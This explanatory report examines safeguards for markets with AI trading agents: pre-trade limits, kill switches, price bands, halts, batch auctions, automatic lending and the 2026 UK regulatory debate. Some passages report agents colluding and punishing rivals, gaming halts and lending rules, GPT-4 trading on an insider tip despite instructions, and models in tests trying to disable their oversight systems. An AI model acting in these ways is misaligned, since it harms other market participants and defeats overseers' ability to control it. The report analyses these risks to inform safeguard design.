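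A statistical test for collusion could accuse many innocent firms, because collusion may be rare. If 10 of 1,000 agents collude, and the test flags 90 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest, it flags 9 guilty agents and about 20 innocent ones. More than two thirds of the accused firms would be innocent, and each would have to explain an agent that nobody can interpret. They could run Dou and colleagues' test for retaliation on a copy of the agent, but a regulator might reasonably doubt that the simulation matched the market. The remedy is also awkward, because a court can't easily order a fund to buy more shares than it wants.

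Brunnermeier also considers requiring a person to approve trades above a certain size, so that somebody is liable. The agent acts alone most of the time if the threshold is high, and people start to approve everything without thinking if it is low. A person who can't understand the trade approves it blindly however much time she has, so she would be liable for a decision she couldn't judge.

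## Controls that must work faster than people

To stop a crash in progress, a safeguard has to act before anyone understands the cause. Knight Capital's warning emails and account limit failed because neither could block an order unless a person intervened.

Safeguards differ in what triggers them, how fast they act and which effect they address.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Speed | Effect it addresses |
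|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | An order that breaks a preset limit on price, size or exposure | Microseconds, before the order reaches the exchange | A faulty program |
| Cancel-all function | A person, or a program that monitors orders | Almost at once after the trigger | A faulty or misbehaving program |
| Price bands | An order that would trade too far from recent prices | At once | Sudden moves in one share |
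| Market-wide halt | A large fall in a share index | At once, followed by a pause of 15 minutes or more | Crashes that last minutes or hours |
| Frequent batch auction | None, because it is always on | Every fraction of a second | Latency races |
| Automatic central bank lending | A preset sign of stress | Seconds, in principle | Runs and forced sales |
| Human approval | A trade above a set size | Seconds to hours | Large mistakes by one agent |

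### Limits on each firm's orders

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. Some brokers had been letting fast-trading customers send orders to exchanges in the broker's name without any checks. The rule requires a broker's systems to automatically reject any order that would take the broker or its customer past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker has to control these checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. It also sets the limits, which only have to be reasonable.

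Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under this rule. Its faulty program built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit could not block orders. If it could have, it would have stopped the program in about a second at that average pace.

A limit on one firm does much less against a feedback crash. The fund manager's program in May 2010 sold in small pieces, each of which would have passed an automated check. The ten firms in the example, whose programs together push the amplification factor above 1, could also all stay within sensible limits while the price collapsed.

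Since 2018, EU law has required any firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its waiting orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a firm's orders if the firm's own systems fail or a regulator suspends it. Firms must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat before it shuts down until a member of staff restarts it.

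The firm's monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. A trading system that takes 10 microseconds per response could respond 500,000 times in that period. Cancelling orders also doesn't undo completed trades. If Knight had cancelled everything after ten minutes, it would still have had to close roughly $1.5 billion of positions.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

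Since 2013, US exchanges have used price bands to prevent trades like the penny sales of May 2010. For most large companies' shares, the bands are 5 percent above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. For most smaller companies' shares, the bands are 10 percent. The bands are wider for very cheap shares and for many shares near the end of the day.

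If the lowest offer to sell falls to the lower band, traders have 15 seconds to bring the price back inside. If they don't, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. Computers block trades outside the bands instantly, but people get time to look for the cause only if trading pauses. A typical ultrafast extreme event moves a price by 1 or 2 percent, which is too little to reach the bands.

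Pausing trading in individual shares can cause problems of its own. On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Asian markets, US exchanges paused trading in 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. Arbitrageurs normally close such gaps by buying the fund and selling the shares it holds, but that is risky when some of those shares are not trading.

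A market-wide halt stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent, trading stops for the rest of the day. The first two thresholds don't apply after 3:25 p.m. The rule in force in May 2010 required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell just over 9 percent at its worst, so the halt wasn't triggered. The five-second pause in E-mini trading was far better suited to a crash that took minutes, because it reacted to the order book and not to the day's total fall.

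### Do halts make falls worse?

The prospect of a trading halt can encourage the selling that the halt is meant to stop. Suppose the market is down 6 percent and a fund has to sell $10 million of shares today to meet a margin call. If the market falls 7 percent and trading halts, the fund may miss the lender's deadline or have to sell at a much lower price when trading resumes. The fund therefore sells now, which brings the halt closer and gives other funds the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. It is a case of strategic complementarity, and it raises the amplification factor near the threshold.

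Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived the effect in a mathematical model. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their holdings during a halt, so they sell beforehand. Prices become more volatile as they near the threshold, and the market is more likely to reach it.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day when it fell 7 percent. The index reached both thresholds on the first trading day. Three days later, it reached them again after about 15 minutes of actual trading, most of it before the first halt. Once trading resumed, the index fell the last 2 percent in only a minute or two. The regulator dropped the rule that night.

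The halts don't explain the whole episode, because Chinese shares also fell more than 5 percent on two other days that month, after the rule had ended. A market that reaches a threshold was usually falling already, so a rapid fall toward it doesn't prove that traders sold because a halt was near. To show that, researchers need to know how traders would have behaved without the halt.

More detailed studies give mixed results. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz examined orders on the New York Stock Exchange in October 1997, when market-wide halts first stopped US trading, and found that traders sped up their trades as a halt approached. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied Taiwanese shares, whose prices couldn't move more than 7 percent in a day. It found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they did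 so towards the lower one.

US market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020. On three of those days, the index fell 7 percent within about five minutes of the opening, which left little time for a magnet effect to build. The index never fell 13 percent, the threshold for a second halt. The exchanges and other firms that reviewed the halts concluded that they had calmed the market. These reviewers had helped run the system they were judging, but their conclusion is consistent with its design, since the first two US thresholds are 6 points apart, while China's were only 2 points apart.

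The evidence favours keeping halts and spacing the thresholds widely. But it comes from markets in which people made many of the decisions to sell, and trading agents might learn to exploit the rule. Brunnermeier calls a halt "just another specification to game". An agent could deliberately trigger a halt to freeze out its rivals, or place its orders to profit when trading resumes. Triggering a halt is easier with one thinly traded share than with the S&P 500, where an agent would have to move the prices of hundreds of companies.

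### A batch auction in numbers

Unlike halts, which act only in an emergency, frequent batch auctions are always in effect. They collect orders over a short interval and clear them together at one price. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed them as a remedy for latency races.

Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $50.02 and news raises their value to $50.10. In today's continuous market, a trader who is 5 microseconds faster buys them all, and the market maker loses $80. If the exchange instead holds an auction every 100 milliseconds and the news arrives 40 milliseconds after the last one, the market maker has 60 milliseconds to cancel. That is thousands of times longer than it needs, so nobody gains anything by reacting first.

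The 5 microseconds matter only if the news arrives so late that the faster trader can still act before the auction and the market maker can't. If news is equally likely at any moment, the chance of this is

speed advantage / auction interval = 5 microseconds / 100,000 microseconds = 1 in 20,000

Aquilina and colleagues counted about 537 races a day in the shares of each of Britain's largest companies. At that rate, a share would have one such case about every 37 trading days.

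Even then, the traders would have to compete on price. Suppose three fast traders each bid for 1,000 shares, at $50.07, $50.08 and $50.09. Only 1,000 shares are for sale, so the price has to be above $50.08 to leave a single buyer. If it is set halfway between $50.08 and $50.09, the highest bidder pays $50.085, and the market maker loses $15 instead of $80. Sending the first message gives a trader no advantage. If only one fast trader gets an order in, it can still buy at $50.02 and take the full $80, but this happens too rarely to justify spending much on speed.

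An ordinary investor waits an average of 50 milliseconds, which a person wouldn't notice. In return, market makers no longer have to charge a wider spread to cover the losses from sniping.

Auctions are difficult to adopt in practice because shares trade on many exchanges at once. If only one exchange adopts them, the races continue on the others, and traders may prefer an exchange where they can trade immediately. In March 2020, Taiwan replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading.

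Batch auctions would do little about most of the other harms. A large sell order would still lower the price if there were few buyers, and a hundred funds that rely on the same faulty model would still sell together. In a feedback crash, batch auctions would make each round of reactions take at least 100 milliseconds. But with an amplification factor of 1.2, nine rounds would still lower the price by 26 percent in under a second, too fast for a person to stop.

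Batch auctions would make spoofing somewhat harder. If the exchange keeps orders secret until each auction, a fake order cancelled before the auction misleads nobody. To mislead anyone, a spoofer would have to leave the order in for at least one auction, where it might trade.

Brunnermeier also suggests batch auctions as a defense against collusion, along with random clearing times and less detailed public data, because they would make it harder to see who had broken the pattern and would slow retaliation. But the simulated market of Dou and colleagues already cleared once per period, and their programs still learned to punish a deviation in the next period. Hiding the last price removed the collusion, but it would also deprive everybody else of a price they use to judge what a share is worth.

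### Deliberate delays

Some exchanges slow trading down without holding auctions. IEX, an American exchange, sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of fibre that delays it by 350 microseconds. The delay gives IEX time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before a faster trader can trade at the old prices. It doesn't change which trader's order arrives first, because it is the same for everyone.

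Other exchanges delay only orders that would trade immediately, not cancellations. This gives market makers time to avoid sniping, but it also lets them display attractive prices and withdraw them when a genuine investor tries to trade. The SEC rejected a proposal of this kind in 2020. None of these delays is long enough for a person to intervene.

### Agents that account for the harm they cause

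In her June 2026 speech, Breeden raised three questions to explore about agentic trading. The first was whether a market-wide safeguard, modelled on the circuit breaker or the kill switch, could restrict or halt trading when malfunctioning AI was causing a collapse. The second was whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims, and the third was whether simulations could reveal how agents behave together.

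An agent's objective could include public policy aims through a penalty:

reward = profit − (penalty rate × estimated harm to the market)

An agent might earn $10,000 more by selling quickly than by selling slowly, but cause an estimated $30,000 of harm to others. A penalty rate of 0.5 would deduct $15,000 from its reward for selling quickly, making slow selling the better choice. Two earlier experiments support using such penalties, though on a small scale. In one, a penalty for holding too much stopped a market-making algorithm from spoofing. In the other, a penalty for resembling known spoofers did the same for a reinforcement learner.

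The harm is much harder to estimate in a feedback crash. Each of the ten programs in the earlier example adds only 0.12 to the amplification factor, so a penalty based on what one program does by itself would be small. If only one firm adopted the penalty, it would also lose business to its rivals, so regulators would probably have to require it. Language models also may not follow an aim written into their instructions. GPT-4 had been told that its management disapproved of insider trading, but it usually traded on the tip anyway.

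Simulations could help set such penalties. The Bank of England has already run stress exercises in which financial firms say how they would respond to a shock, learn what the others have done and then respond again. AI agents could repeat such an exercise thousands of times. In Project Logos, the Bank of England's joint experiment with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, researchers use language models to simulate portfolio managers and look for the design features that lead them to trade alike. The results will be most useful if the simulated managers resemble the AI agents that firms eventually use.

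### Supervisors with their own AI

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that supervisors need their own AI, connected directly to the AI systems of the firms they oversee. A supervisor's program could test how each firm's agent would respond to a hypothetical shock, without seeing the agent's code or the firm's client data.

No single firm can calculate the combined factor, because none of the ten knows how the other nine programs behave. A supervisor could ask all ten how much they would sell after a 1 percent fall, estimate the effect on prices and discover that the factor is 1.2. If it then required each program to sell half as much, the factor would drop to 0.6, and a 1 percent shock would lead to a total fall of 2.5 percent.

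The calculation is reliable only if the answers are. A program might behave differently in a real fall, or a firm might update it the next day. Brunnermeier wants supervisors to have access to a more capable model than any available to the public, and would block a release until they do. That would help if supervisors could judge the better model's output. It would also let a slow public agency delay a technology with uses far outside finance.

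### Lending before anyone asks

When a fund or bank needs cash, a central bank can lend it money against its investments so it doesn't have to sell them cheaply. Officials usually decide on these loans case by case, sometimes over a weekend. Danielsson and Uthemann think this process is too slow for a crisis driven by AI, and propose facilities that lend automatically under preset conditions.

In the earlier example, customers tried to withdraw $30 billion within ten minutes from a bank that could pay out less than $16 billion. If an automatic facility lent the bank another $15 billion against its bonds in those ten minutes, the bank could pay everyone. The promise of a loan might be enough to prevent a run. In the redemption game, investors ran on the middling fund because early sales reduced what was left for those who stayed. If agents know in advance that a central bank will lend the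 fund the cash to pay them, they have no reason to leave, and the facility may never lend anything.

An automatic facility that lent the weak fund $100 per share could lose public money and reward bad management, because the fund's investments were worth only $90 per share even if no investors withdrew. Lending less than the collateral is worth gives some protection, but the facility has to value the investments within minutes, when their prices are least reliable.

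Brunnermeier points out that even human officials struggle under time pressure to distinguish a borrower that is short of cash from one that is insolvent. He also expects agents to learn the conditions for support and arrange their positions to meet them. He prefers simple, strict rules because every extra condition gives an agent something else to exploit. The simplest rule, lending only against government bonds at a high rate, would be hard to exploit but wouldn't help a fund that owned anything else.

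### Separate markets and varied agents

Brunnermeier's main structural proposal is to split the market into two venues, one for slow, simple orders and one for the fast orders that AI dominates. If the AI venue broke down, people could keep trading in the other. The slow venue would also preserve human trading skills that might otherwise disappear.

Splitting a market into a fast venue and a slow one would cost investors money every day. Suppose the single market has buyers for 1,000 shares at the best price, and the split leaves buyers for 800 in the fast venue and 200 in the slow one. Selling 500 shares in the slow venue would then push the price down, although the same sale wouldn't have moved the price in the single market. If such costs drive most investors to the fast venue, the slow one will be too small to act as a fallback.

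Separation also fails if arbitrageurs trade in both venues. In May 2010, the E-mini and the shares traded in different markets, and arbitrage spread the fall from one to the other within minutes. But if regulators forbid arbitrage, the same share could have two quite different prices. Brunnermeier accepts lower efficiency in normal times to stop a collapse from spreading.

He would also require variety in how trading agents are built. Anand and colleagues found that Q-learners coordinate more than language models do, and Brunnermeier reasons that mixing types would make collusion harder. Variety should also reduce the chance that a hundred funds sell because of the same mistake, but it can't prevent a run in which every investor has good reason to leave once the others do. To require it, a regulator would have to tell some firms to use a model they think is worse. Limits on how much of a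 market can rely on one supplier would be easier to enforce.

### Approval by a person

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed that firms require a person to approve high-risk actions by AI agents, such as transactions above certain thresholds. Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported that the proposals weren't binding. The board warned that an agent could stray from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could step in.

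Suppose an agent sends 20,000 orders a day and 1 percent of them are above the threshold for human approval. If a person needs five minutes to understand each one, checking those 200 orders takes more than 16 hours. An agent can also stay below a $10 million threshold by sending a hundred orders of $100,000, so the threshold would have to apply to its total trading over some period. And a market maker can't wait for approval before cancelling an offer that has just become too cheap.

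A more basic limit of human approval is that the approver may not foresee how trading programs will interact. In May 2010, people at the fund manager chose to sell 75,000 contracts and chose the program that sold them. They didn't foresee how other programs would respond, and a second approver probably wouldn't have either.

Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person for every agent action. People could instead approve an agent's operating limits, the release of new versions and any large change in strategy. These decisions are rare enough for someone to spend a day on each, and automatic checks can enforce them afterwards.

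### Is a kill switch an illusion?

A kill switch for one faulty program is uncontroversial, but Brunnermeier thinks a switch that stops AI trading across a whole market could cause more chaos than it prevents.

A switch that stops an agent from trading can interrupt trades that belong together. Suppose an agent buys $5 million of shares and is about to sell futures to protect itself against a fall. If the switch stops it between the two trades and the market then falls 10 percent, it loses $500,000 instead of almost nothing. Its lender may then make a margin call, which the agent can't meet by selling its shares because it can no longer trade.

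A second reason is that algorithms supply most of the liquidity. If AI agents placed 80 percent of the buy orders in a market, removing them would leave only a fifth of those orders, and a sale that used to lower the price by 0.5 percent might lower it by about 2.5 percent. Brunnermeier argues that a society could eventually depend so heavily on AI trading that nobody would dare use the switch. He compares using it to shutting down electronic payments and expecting people to manage with cash.

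This argument is strongest when the agents are the buyers and people are the sellers. If the agents are causing the fall, stopping them removes most of the selling, and the effect on the price depends on who is still trading. During a crash, a supervisor may not know which of these is happening.

A switch could do less damage by blocking only trades that increase an agent's risk, so that the agent in the example could still sell its futures. South Korea already has a limited switch for program trading, a kind of algorithmic trading that buys or sells whole baskets of shares automatically. When futures on the country's main index move at least 5 percent and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes but lets other traders continue.

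A market-wide halt also differs from stopping one class of traders because it freezes buyers and sellers alike. The four halts of March 2020 didn't produce the chaos that Brunnermeier describes. On 1 October 2020, a hardware failure closed the Tokyo Stock Exchange for the whole day, and trading resumed normally the next morning. This shows that a large market can survive an unplanned stop on an ordinary day, but not that it can do so in a panic.

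Brunnermeier himself thinks separate markets would make a kill switch more credible, because essential trading could move to the venue that stayed open. His objection is therefore strongest against a switch without a fallback, which is the only kind regulators could use today.

A kill switch for AI agents also needs a way to identify their orders. EU records show which algorithm was behind a trade, but not whether it learned its strategy. The agent must also be unable to disable or evade the switch. Brunnermeier cites controlled tests in which some models tried to do this to their oversight systems. A control inside the exchange or the broker is therefore safer than telling the agent to stop.

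### The regulatory dispute of 2026

Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that in May 2024 Jonathan Hall, a Bank of England committee member, warned that trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, and told heads of trading they would be held responsible if anything went wrong. In October 2025 he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets for the time being, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He described the job as monitoring whether AI use was growing as expected and looking for risks nobody had thought of.

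In January 2026 the committee called the stance of the Bank and the FCA a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm". Its chair, Meg Hillier, said she did not believe the financial sector was prepared for a major AI incident. In April the Bank rejected the committee's description and pointed to its simulations. But Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank and the FCA also agreed that month to take further steps.

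Both sides have a point. The Bank was doing research rather than just waiting, but none of its work had yet produced a new control on trading.

Others worry more about overregulation. They argue that competition between algorithms has already made trading cheaper and that new firms entering a market weaken collusion. Costly rules might keep new firms out and protect the large ones. American regulators have acted on similar concerns. In 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed rules for automated trading that would have given it access to firms' source code without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly, and in 2020 the agency withdrew the plan and told exchanges to follow general principles for preventing disruption.

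The evidence for this position is good on everyday costs but weaker on crashes, because competition gives no firm a reason to reduce the combined amplification factor. A firm that sells more slowly when prices are falling gets a worse price, while its rivals share the benefit of the slower selling.

In 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* said that AI could make markets more efficient, but could also lead firms to act together in ways that reduce stability. Breeden said in June that responsible adoption was in everyone's interest, since AI was likely to be a main source of long-term growth. Banning agents from trading would prevent some crashes, but would also mean losing better forecasts, cheaper execution and any help agents could provide by buying during a panic.

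### What regulators had decided by late November

Jonathan Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech to a quantitative finance workshop. According to Jakubowski, Hall's warning now also covered the supply of liquidity.

Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that systemically important parts of finance still made limited use of agentic AI. The committee wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority, and recognised that harm could arise even if every agent did what its owner intended.

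That leaves open which safeguards should apply at each level of an agent's authority. In the British survey of October, 46 percent of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set limits, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent had fully autonomous agents. These agents do many jobs besides trading, but automatic limits already seem to matter more in practice than a switch for fully autonomous agents.

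No regulator appears to have adopted a halt or kill switch specifically for AI trading since Breeden raised the idea. Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, told the Treasury Committee in October that he wasn't asking for new powers over AI yet. Legal 500 reports that the FCA will instead extend its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. Milliken and Seers report that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called in November for more international testing, including with China, of new AI models before and after their release.

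The danger of waiting to regulate depends on how quickly rules can follow an accident. After the flash crash of May 2010, US regulators took five weeks to approve a temporary system for pausing trading in individual shares, but almost three years to bring in the price bands that replaced it. They could approve the pauses quickly because exchanges already knew how to pause a share. Exchanges don't yet know which orders come from learning agents, so a temporary halt for those agents would take longer to build. Requiring firms to label these orders would barely restrict the technology, and regulators would need the labels for almost all of the stronger controls.
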